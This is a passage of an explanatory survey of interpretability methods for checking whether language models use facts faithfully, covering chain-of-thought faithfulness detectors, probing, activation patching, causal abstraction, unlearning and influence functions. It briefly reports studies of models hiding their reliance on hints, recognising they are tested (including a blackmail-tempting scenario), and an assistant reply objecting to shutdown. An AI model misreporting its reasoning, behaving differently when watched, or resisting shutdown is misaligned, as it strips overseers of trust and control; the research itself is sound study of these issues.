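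Gurnee and colleagues invited comments from the neuroscientists whose theory of the human brain had inspired the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) stress that a reportable representation is one the model could express if asked, even if it doesn't appear in the model's actual answer. They also compare the J-space with human introspection, which they consider largely limited to slow, step-by-step thought. People often invent accounts of their other mental processes. Dehaene and Naccache suspect a similar gap in language models, though they say it is not yet well documented, and cite the model that misreports how it adds as an example.

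This gap limits what a list of words can explain. Before the model answers 36 + 59, the readout might contain "95", but that wouldn't show whether the model had carried the 1 or combined an estimate of the sum with its last digit. The J-space can supply intermediate results, but the procedure that connects them may lie outside it.

The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Swapping number words also often failed to change the answer, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the directions for their names poorly match how it represents them. So if "teeth" never appears in the readouts when a model answers the tetracycline question, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't use the fact about teeth.

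### Detecting unfaithful text

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use the Jacobian lens to detect unfaithful chains of thought. They divide each chain into five stages and read the activations at many layers in each stage. They compare pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains on the same question to find the words whose directions best distinguish the two. A simple classifier then labels each chain as faithful or unfaithful based on which of these words appear, where in the network they appear, and how they change as the chain goes on.

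They tested the method, called VERITAS, on two collections of labelled chains. BonaFide has 1,016 chains from ten models, and in every chain the model followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. A chain is labelled faithful if it contains an admission of relying on the hint, and 87.5% of the chains contain none. FaithCoT-Bench has 1,304 chains from four models on algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biomedicine, which experts labelled by hand.

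Because the labels are unbalanced, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing gives 50%. Averaged over BonaFide and the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench, the results were:

| Method | Activations from Qwen3-4B | Activations from Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 74.9% | 73.7% |
| Probe on the last token of the chain | 63.7% | 64.4% |
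| Tracing the answer's probability through the chain | 65.5% | 61.1% |
| Cutting the chain short | 60.7% | 56.4% |
| A language model judging the text | 57.5% | 50.2% |

In the last row, the columns refer to two small judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the comparison may understate what a stronger judge could do. VERITAS beats the probe by about 10 percentage points, which is the 16.0% relative gain given in the abstract. The abstract also gives a 28.4% gain over the judge, but this does not match these results, which imply about 20 points. The advantage also varies. VERITAS scored 85.2% on BonaFide with Qwen3-4B, only 3 points above the last-token probe, and 64.1% on the biomedical questions.

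These scores probably do not measure how a model represents its own reasoning. Wang and colleagues recorded activations from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B as those models processed finished chains, which in most cases a different model had written. Those activations can reflect features of the text, such as whether it mentions a hint, but not a calculation that GPT-4o-mini performed and left out. The two models achieved nearly the same accuracy, as one would expect if much of the signal came from the text.

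BonaFide's labels depend on whether the text mentions using the hint, which a reader who knows the hint could check. The experts who labelled FaithCoT-Bench could not observe the computation in GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. VERITAS may predict such judgments well, but to show that it detects a mismatch between the stated reasoning and the computation, researchers would need to record each model's own activations as it writes and establish by intervention what caused its answer.

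The method generalises moderately well. Wang and colleagues report that a classifier trained on one part of FaithCoT-Bench and tested on another was 88% to 90% as accurate as one trained on the part being tested. But guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so a classifier that scored 64% instead of 72%, for example, would be 89% as accurate but have lost more than a third of the advantage over guessing.

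### Checking an account made of words

Like a self-explanation, an NLA's description is text that a language model has written about a computation, so it also needs to be checked. Asking a third model to check it would only produce another text that needs checking. To avoid this regress, the check has to be a test whose result does not depend on what any of these models writes.

Interventions can provide such a test. From the claim that an activation represents Texas, researchers can predict what the original model will answer when they replace that activation with one for California. The model's answer will confirm or contradict the prediction whether the claim came from a person, a graph or an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat NLA descriptions as sources of hypotheses and check important ones by other methods.

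Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best where it is least needed. Researchers can check a claim about a rhyme by changing the rhyme, but they most want NLAs to detect hidden goals and unspoken suspicions. They have no independent record of the truth for these, except in models where they planted the goal themselves.

Evidence on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, illustrates the difficulty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of many Opus 4.6 transcripts and counted a transcript as showing awareness if the NLA's description of any of them mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations met it, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate rose when the researchers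 pushed the activations towards awareness of testing, fell when they pushed the other way, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

These results make it unlikely that the NLA was inventing its mentions of testing, but they do not establish that the activations represent a belief. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a model that merely registered artificial wording or a familiar exam format would produce the same pattern. The measure also misses cases. In a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected awareness of testing less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the random sample of tokens seldom included the relevant passage.

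Better interventions could distinguish these explanations even without a record of the model's beliefs. Researchers could give the model genuine requests that look like exam questions, and realistic tests that differ from genuine requests only in a sentence revealing that they are tests. If the NLA's output mentioned testing when that sentence was present, but not when a genuine request merely looked like an exam question, the claim about belief would be better supported. Researchers could then change the activation and see whether the model behaved as it does when told that nobody is testing it.

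## How to test that a particular fact was used, and used properly

A model might refuse tetracycline for a six-year-old because the drug discolours growing teeth, or because its training text often paired children and tetracycline with a warning. The refusal reads the same either way. To say that the model used the fact about teeth properly is to make four claims, and each needs its own test:

- Presence: the model contains the fact, and the fact is available where the model works out its answer.
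- Effect: the answer would have been different without the fact.
- Role: the fact affects the answer in the way the proposed reasoning requires, here by combining with the child's age to imply a harm.
- Scope: the model relies on the fact only where it holds, and a graver consideration can outweigh it.

Information can be present and affect the answer, yet be the wrong thing to rely on. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.) Both systems labelled photographs from a collection of 9,963 images, and both did very well on the collection's test images. The researchers scored each part of an image for its contribution to the label. For the network, the highest scores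 fell on the horse and its rider. For the older classifier, they often fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the source of the photograph.

When the researchers cut out the tag, the older classifier's answer became much weaker, but the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from car to horse. The tag was present and affected the classifier's answer, but it is not evidence of what a picture shows. Because the tag appeared on horse pictures throughout the collection, test images from the same collection could not expose the error.

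### Finding information and removing it

A probe tests only whether a network's activations contain a fact. Suppose a network copies the patient's age into one of its activations, but every later weight that multiplies this number is zero. A probe could read the age perfectly, but changing the number would never change an answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a small network of this kind to show that a probe's success does not establish that the information affects the output.

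One way to test for use is to remove the information and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early language model from Google that predicts words from their context. They trained a probe to read a property such as part of speech from the activations. The probe's weights define a direction, w, and the researchers subtracted whatever part of each activation h lay along it:

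h′ = h − (w · h) w

(Here w has length 1.) They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts words.

Removing anything from a network may damage it, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows the accuracy of the probe and of BERT's word predictions:

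| Property | Probe | Words, before removal | Words, after removal | Words, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could detect where phrases began, but removing this information did not make BERT's word predictions less accurate. Removing part of speech lowered their accuracy by 32 points, far more than the random control did, so the predictions depended on that information. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on a property, though six is a small number for such a test.

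Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The method had to remove 738 directions to eliminate them, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

The result for phrases applies only to the last stage of the network. BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. But when a property is removed from an earlier layer, BERT can often recover it later on. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) suggests that BERT also encodes such properties in ways that a linear probe cannot detect, which would make the removal incomplete.

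Testing for the fact about teeth is harder than testing for part of speech, which is a property of the input text. The question does not mention tooth damage, so the model has to recall it. A researcher could train a probe to separate drugs that harm growing teeth from those that do not, but the probe might succeed just by memorizing which drug names belong in which group. The probe would be evidence that the model represents the harm only if it also worked on drugs that were not in the probe's training examples.

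### Measuring an effect by patching

Activation patching measures an effect without deleting anything. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations of one component, such as the MLP in a certain layer. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". This is the corrupted run.
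3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace that component's activations with the saved ones. This is the patched run.

If the patched run produces "Paris", the component probably helps the model to recall where a landmark is. Researchers usually report the result as a fraction of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 90% in the clean run, 2% in the corrupted run and 46% in the patched run. The effect is (46 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 0.5, so this component restores half of the difference. A component that restores none of it scores 0, and one that restores all of it scores 1.

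Patching activations can show that they affect a model's answer, but not which information in them caused the effect. A researcher might patch activations from a question about a child into the same question about an adult, and the model might then no longer recommend the drug. The patched activations might represent tooth damage, or only that the patient is a child.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, propose a more targeted test as part of a method for extracting knowledge that a model does not express. The method first locates features that distinguish the right answer from wrong ones, then verifies them, then amplifies them to change what the model says. To verify a feature, the researchers push the activation h a small distance ε along the feature's direction v, and then the same distance the other way:

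score = [P(right answer with h + εv) − P(right answer with h − εv)] / 2ε

If a push of 0.1 raises the probability of a correct refusal to 70%, and the opposite push lowers it to 64%, the score is 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3. This is above their threshold of 0.15, so they would count the feature as genuine knowledge.

But a feature that made the model refuse every drug to every patient would also pass whenever refusal was the right answer. The score measures the feature's effect, so "knowledge" is too strong a word for it. The published procedure also uses the correct answer to each question to choose which direction to push, then counts a success when the push produces that answer. It might therefore succeed on questions whose answers the model never learned. The reported averages are also unreliable, because the paper gives 84.7% for its own method and 78.5% for the main competing method, but the figures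 in its results table average 83.4% and 74.0%.

### Testing the role

In an interchange intervention, the researcher predicts exactly how a patch will change the model's answer. The researcher first writes the model's supposed reasoning as a small algorithm with named intermediate values. The patch then replaces one of those values in the model, and the model's answer must match what the algorithm would give with the same replacement.

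Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at a particular location, and then adds z. Given 1, 2, 3, it answers 6. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5, 6, copies the activations at that location, and inserts them into the run on 1, 2, 3. If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network should now compute 4 + 5 + 3 and answer 12. Any other answer counts against the hypothesis, even if inserting the activations changed the output.

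One successful swap is not enough, because another hypothesis may predict the same output. If the location held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the network would compute 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. Taking the activations from a run on 4, 5, 9 would separate the two hypotheses, which then predict 12 and 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. If the network and the algorithm also agree for every other intermediate value, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it correctly describes how the answer depends on those values while leaving out the rest of the computation.

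Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with many words like "every", "some" and "not". BERT got 88.5% of the test questions right and an older type of network got 46.3%. The swaps showed that BERT had partly learned the step-by-step logic behind the correct labels, but gave no sign that the older network had. The experiment that changed Texas to California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same structure, because the researchers could predict "Sacramento" before they made the swap.

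When asked about tetracycline, a model might first determine whether the patient's teeth are still growing and whether the drug harms growing teeth. If both are true, it infers that the drug would harm the patient, then weighs that harm against the need for treatment. Suppose researchers find activations that seem to represent growing teeth and copy them from a question about a child into one about an adult. If the model uses this algorithm, it should now refuse tetracycline but still allow an antibiotic that does not affect teeth. If it refuses both drugs, the activations probably represent something broader, such as a reason for caution with children.

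### Controls for knowledge of the world

*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) uses swaps to study sentences that take unstated knowledge to understand. One pair was "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available". "He" is Paul in the first and George in the second, and working this out takes some knowledge of telephone calls. The researchers swapped activations between the two sentences at each word and layer of ALBERT, a language model related to BERT, and measured how much this shifted the model's choice between Paul and George.

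A shift by itself might only reflect sensitivity to particular words, so the researchers repeated the swaps with pairs that differed in wording but not in meaning, such as "accessible" and "available", and found no significant effect. Another control replaced the clue from meaning with one from grammar, as in "They tried to call George but ___ weren't", where the plural verb alone shows who is meant.

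Information from the grammatical clue went fairly directly to the position of the missing pronoun. With the clue from meaning, swaps at other words, including "tried to call", had an effect before swaps at the pronoun did. The two kinds of clue seem to take partly different routes through the network. This is better evidence that meaning plays a role than a single successful patch would be, but it does not show which fact about telephone calls the model used. ALBERT answered both sentences correctly for only 31.5% of the pairs, compared with 94.1% for people, and the main analysis covers only sentences the model got right.

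### Sensitivity to the wrong things

A model that uses the right fact may also respond to things that should not matter. CALM, a framework by Davies and colleagues, tests both whether a model uses the right fact and whether it ignores the others. They tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on 14 sets of fill-in-the-blank sentences, each about one relation between words. For example, "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light" is about the relation between a thing and its category. For every set, they altered the model's representation of each of the 14 relations in turn. The model's answers should change when they alter the relation the sentence is about, and stay the same when they alter any of the other 13.

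The competence score measures how closely the model's answers follow this pattern:

| Model | Accuracy | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.310 | 0.381 |
| RoBERTa | 0.309 | 0.334 |
| A model that changes its answer after every alteration | – | 0.071 |

The two models are almost equally accurate, but RoBERTa depends somewhat more on relations that are irrelevant to the question. Davies and colleagues think this dependence could explain why small changes in wording can make these models fail.

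A high score means little until the researcher has checked that altering the relevant relation changes the model's answer. A model that always changes its answer scores 0.071, or 1/14, because it behaves correctly only for the one relation that matters. This implies that the 14 alterations count equally, in which case a model that never changed its answer would behave correctly for the other 13 and score 0.93.

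CALM and *MechELK* both intervene on a model's representations. In *MechELK*, Park and colleagues accept a direction if it makes the right answer more likely. CALM also requires the answer to stay the same when something irrelevant changes, a test that would count against a general tendency to refuse drugs.

### How much freedom the mapping has

Every test of a role needs a rule for translating between the activations and the values in the proposed algorithm. Most researchers assume a linear mapping, in which a value lies along one or a few directions in activation space.

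Without that assumption, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, any network can match any algorithm under reasonable conditions if the mapping can be as complicated as the researcher likes. A successful match is then no evidence that the network uses that algorithm. Intuitively, a powerful enough mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. It could read the three numbers from the activations, calculate the algorithm's result, and write back whatever activations make the network produce it.

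The linear assumption prevents this, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that assumption. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a value that a pretrained large language model uses but represents non-linearly. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do have such representations. Linear mappings are so far a sensible working choice for language models. But if a linear search for the fact about teeth finds nothing, the model may still represent it in some other way.

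### Unlearning a written step

The methods described so far require someone to find the relevant activations. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) instead start from the written reasoning and change the model's weights in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They argue that deleting a sentence from a chain of thought leaves the knowledge behind it in the model, which may recall it again.

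They had a model write a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question, then split the chain into sentences. For one sentence at a time, they retrained part of the model's MLPs in five short rounds to make it less likely to write that sentence's content words. They then asked the question again without letting the model write any reasoning. They counted the chain as faithful if unlearning at least one of the sentences changed the answer.

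The experiments covered four models with at most 8 billion weights and four sets of questions. Unlearning a step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of chains, depending on the model and the questions. The older test of inserting a mistake into the text changed the answer for 16% to 65%. Unlearning changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

Retraining could also have damaged the model in general. After unlearning each step, the researchers checked 20 other questions from the same set, and on average 95% to 99.5% of the answers stayed the same. Accuracy on a broad set of exam questions barely changed. These are good results for a single step, but a chain has several steps and passes the test if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. If each step had a 3% chance of changing the answer through unrelated damage, a chain of five steps would have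 a 14% chance of passing for the wrong reason. The true rate of damage may be lower, because some of the other questions needed the same knowledge as the unlearned step.

If the answer does not change, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer, or the written step may have played no part. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as a lower bound on how many chains are faithful, provided that the intended unlearning caused the changes they saw. They also found that the answer changed more often where the unlearning was stronger, with a correlation of 0.935, and see this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger retraining also does more damage to the model, which could explain some of the correlation.

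The method works only for questions that a model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used it under the same restriction. This excludes the questions for which the model most needs its written steps, so the results mainly concern whether the text matches the model's latent reasoning.

People rated how well each of 100 steps supported the model's answer, and their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the step.

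### The tetracycline rule as a worked test

The following figures are invented. A researcher writes 100 cases in which a child under eight has an infection and someone asks whether to give tetracycline. The model refuses in 96 of them. She then changes only the age, so that each patient is an adult, and the model refuses in 40. Finally, she suppresses the fact that the drug harms growing teeth and repeats both sets:

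| Patient | Refusals, fact intact | Refusals, fact suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 96 | 90 |
| Adult | 40 | 40 |

Age accounts for 96 − 40 = 56 percentage points of the refusal rate. Suppressing the fact removes only 6 of those points, about a tenth. The model still refuses children 50 points more often than adults, so age also leads to refusal in some other way. That could be a learned age limit like MYCIN's, or an association between children, the drug and warnings. If the model cites tooth damage for all 96 refusals, its explanation is plausible every time, but this test supports it in few cases.

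Even the 6-point drop in refusals could be due to chance. If six answers changed from refusal to approval and none changed the other way, a result this one-sided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If nine changed one way and three the other, the net change would still be six, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The researcher should also suppress an unrelated fact about the drug, such as that patients should take it on an empty stomach. If refusals then fell to 90 as well, the 6-point drop would reflect general damage to the model.

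### Why a small effect can be misleading

The 6 points may understate how much the fact about teeth matters, partly because the suppression may be incomplete. Language models often store a fact in several places, and Tutek and colleagues' unlearning method reduced the probability of the targeted sentence by only 19% to 72% on average. They did not aim for 100% because that would probably have harmed the model's ability to write.

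Counting refusals can also miss a change that measuring probabilities would reveal. Suppose the model was 99% likely to refuse a case before the suppression and is 70% likely to refuse it afterward. If it always gives its most likely answer, it still refuses, so the count stays the same.

Other parts of the network may also take over when researchers disable a component. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that later components of a language model that are normally inactive can perform the disabled component's function. Patching then underestimates how much it was contributing.

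A similar problem arises if the model has two sufficient reasons to refuse. Suppose that researchers can also suppress the direct association between children and the warning:

| What the researcher suppresses | Refusals in 100 child cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 |
| The fact about teeth | 90 |
| The direct association | 88 |
| Both | 45 |

The fact and the association each seem unimportant when only one is suppressed. But once the association is removed, suppressing the fact lowers refusals from 88 to 45, so the fact alone is enough to produce most of them. In practice, a researcher may not know what the other route is, and so cannot rule out that it is hiding the fact's effect.

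Suppression might have the side effect of making the model less willing to refuse in general, which would exaggerate the fact's role. It might also make the model more cautious because the question now seems unfamiliar, which would hide that role. The adult cases help detect these side effects, since a general change in willingness to refuse would probably show up in them too.

### Patches that create their own effect

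An intervention can also make it look as if the model uses information that it does not use. Makelov and colleagues show how this happens when researchers patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole component.

Suppose a component has two activations, with values (1, 0) for a child and (−1, 0) for an adult. Later layers ignore the first activation. Raising the second to 1 would make the model refuse the drug, but it is 0 for both the child and the adult. So the model uses neither activation to tell children from adults.

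A researcher now patches the diagonal direction, halfway between the two, from the child to the adult. The patch moves the adult's activations along the diagonal until their position on it equals the child's:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second activation is now 1, so the model refuses. The patch produced this refusal through a pathway that was inactive in both original runs. It transferred the difference between the patients from an activation that doesn't affect later layers to one that does, so the researcher only seems to have found the direction that represents childhood.

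This is a particular danger when software searches for the direction that changes the answer most, because such a diagonal scores well. Makelov and colleagues found real examples in a task about names in a sentence and in factual recall, and argue that such directions are probably common in MLPs. They also succeeded on the name task by finding a direction in the running list of numbers that each layer adds to, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. Patches at that point are less prone to the problem. A researcher can also split the direction into the part that later layers ignore and the part they use, and patch only the part they use. In the example, this patch would have no effect, since the second activation is the same for both patients.

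The same problem affects knowledge editing. To support a claim about where a model stores a fact, researchers often edit the weights there and show that the model's answers change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that this test alone does not show that the edit has to be made there, that this is the best place to make it, or that edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger. Editing can work even on weights that do not seem to contain the fact. Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that an edit can open an inactive route, just as a misleading patch can.

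If an engineer edits a model to believe that tetracycline harms adult teeth, and the model starts refusing the drug to adults, the edit shows that the model can act on such a fact. It does not show where the model stored the original fact, or that the model relied on it before. If the model's behavior doesn't change, the result is also hard to interpret, because editing a fact often fails to change the conclusions that should follow from it.

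### Cases that separate the reason from the rule

A researcher can test role and scope without access to the activations by choosing cases in which the fact about teeth and a simple age limit call for different answers:

| Case | Tooth damage weighed against the infection | Age limit of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Six-year-old, ordinary infection | Refuse | Refuse |
| Adult, ordinary infection | Allow | Allow |
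| Ten-year-old whose permanent teeth are forming unusually late | Refuse | Allow |
| Six-year-old, fatal infection that no other drug will cure | Allow | Refuse |
| Six-year-old, fatal infection that another drug will cure | Refuse | Refuse |

The first two cases cannot show whether the model used the reason or only the rule, though a test-writer would think of them first. In the fourth case, Clancey's doctor breaks the rule because he understands it.

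Suppose the researcher adds a sentence to each of her 100 child cases stating that the infection will be fatal and that only tetracycline can cure it. If the model still refuses in 85, it is following the rule even where the reason for it no longer applies. If it refuses in only 10, it may be weighing the two harms, or it may have learned that the word "fatal" usually goes with approving treatment. The last case in the table, where another drug will also cure the infection, separates these possibilities, because a model that weighs the harms should go back to refusing nearly every time.

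If the model uses the fact about teeth, suppressing that fact should make refusals less common in the ordinary child cases. Suppressing it should make little difference in the fatal cases, because the danger of the infection already outweighs the fact.

### How far a pass extends

Suppose probes find the fact, suppressing it changes the model's answers, swaps produce the predicted results, and the model handles the fatal infections correctly. This would be strong evidence that the model uses the fact as a reason in cases like those tested. It would not show where the model learned the fact, which requires evidence about its training data.

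It also wouldn't rule out errors within the same range of cases. If the model makes no mistakes in 100 cases chosen at random from some population, its true error rate in that population could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The 100 successes provide no such bound for other kinds of cases, such as a question that gives only the drug's brand name.

Passing the test for one fact doesn't show that a model would pass it for another. Removing the source tag from the horse pictures hardly affected the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared with the older classifier. But when they later grouped its decisions by which parts of the image had mattered, they found that it recognised some aeroplanes by the border. The network needed square images, so the software had padded the edges of each picture, and around aeroplanes the padding was usually a plain sky blue.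 Changing the padding changed the network's answers considerably. The researchers had missed this reliance on the border when they inspected the images by hand.

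## Tracing an answer to training data and documents

Interventions can show that a model uses the fact about tetracycline and teeth, but not where the model got it. Lenat and Marcus wanted every piece of evidence behind an answer to have a known source. For a language model, the question "Where did it get that?" can mean three different things:

- Which texts contain the claim?
- Which training texts changed the model so that it now gives this answer?
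- Which of the documents supplied with the question did the model rely on this time?

These questions can have different answers. Thousands of web pages may contain the warning about teeth. The model may have learned the warning mainly from a few hundred of them, and may now be repeating it from a leaflet that a doctor pasted into the conversation.

### Where the same words occur

Anyone with access to a model's training data can search it for the words of an answer. Few developers publish that data, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes it for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of it, which for the largest model means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

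The tool uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. From each starting point in a response, it finds the longest sequence of words that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual sequences, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by the distinctive words they share with the whole conversation. Tracing an average response takes about 4.5 seconds.

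In one response, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found these words in the training data, and a user could open the original web page to check them. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat such a document as a cause of the response, or even as support for it. The surrounding text may contradict the matching words, and the model may have learned the fact from other pages that word it differently.

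Matching also fails when the wording of a source has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did, because each renamed variable interrupted the match.

Matches may also cluster in the parts of a response that matter least. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's moral judgments, 86% of the matching tokens were in its reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. Decisions are short, though, so they contain few tokens that could match.

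### Which texts changed the model

The direct way to test whether a training text influenced an answer is to remove the text, retrain the model and compare the answers. Doing this for each of billions of texts would take far too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

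The quantity to explain is the test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a particular text, such as its own answer about tetracycline. The loss is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. The influence of a training example z is the rate at which the test loss changes as training counts z more heavily:

influence of z = −(test gradient)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of z)

A gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the model, showing how fast a loss rises as that weight increases. The test gradient uses the test loss, and the gradient of z uses the loss on the training example. The ᵀ means that the formula multiplies the test gradient with what follows, entry by entry, and adds up the products. H, the Hessian, is a grid of numbers that describes how the slope of the total training loss changes as the weights move. Where the loss curves steeply, changing the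 weights quickly raises the loss on the rest of the training data, so a single example moves them less. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, therefore converts the push from one example into the resulting movement of the weights. The minus sign is there because training moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

In a model with a single weight, the gradients and H are ordinary numbers. If the gradient for z is 3, the test gradient is 2, and H is 6, then the influence is −2 × (1/6) × 3 = −1. In a training set of 1,000 examples, adding another copy of z would lower the test loss by about 1/1,000. A negative influence on the loss means the example made the answer more likely.

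For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have 52 billion rows and as many columns, which is too large to compute directly. The formula also assumes that training ended at a single best set of weights. Large networks have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, which can always be inverted. It treats the model's outputs as changing linearly with the weights, and adds a constant that discourages large changes to the weights. Because this matrix is as large as H, they treat the layers as independent and build each layer's part from two much smaller matrices. They also include only the weights in the MLPs, and search only a fraction of the training texts.

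With these changes, the result now estimates how the finished model would shift if one example counted more while the model stayed close to its present weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this smaller shift, and leave open how well it reflects what happens over a whole training run. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also cautions against treating influence in a neural network as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without the example.

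Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced one reply, in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its subject. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top text was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Influence was generally spread over many texts, so even a perfect method would seldom find a single source for an answer.

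A training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. This fits the finding that a model trained on text that names Daphne Barrington before the film she directed may be unable to name her when asked who directed it.

### Texts that hold the answer and texts that show the method

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare recalling a fact with working out an answer. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each response. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions involving arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations. The researchers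 then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question to see whether any contained the answer:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For the reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed how to solve that kind of problem. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents.

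A keyword search found answers to individual steps further down the ranking for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, so it is unlikely that the arithmetic answers were missing from the top 500 simply because the whole sample lacked them. For slopes and equations the search found only three such steps, so the evidence there is weaker. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, and the researchers did not examine the later training that taught the models to follow instructions. They concede that rare documents outside the sample could hold the answers, but think this improbable for such simple sums.

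The difference matters when a model applies a fact to a particular case. A model that answers the parent who gave only a schoolgirl's circumstances and a brand name may have learned from one set of texts that tetracycline discolours teeth, and from texts about other drugs and patients how to check a drug against a patient's age. Searching the training data for "tetracycline" would find only the first set. Ruis and colleagues tested only mathematics, so it is an assumption that medical reasoning works the same way.

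Influence functions could also help researchers compare an answer with its explanation, by calculating how much each training text influenced one and the other. If texts about tooth discoloration strongly influenced the sentence about teeth but hardly influenced the refusal, the model probably learned the two from different sources. That would be a reason to doubt the explanation, though researchers would still have to confirm that doubt by intervening on the model.

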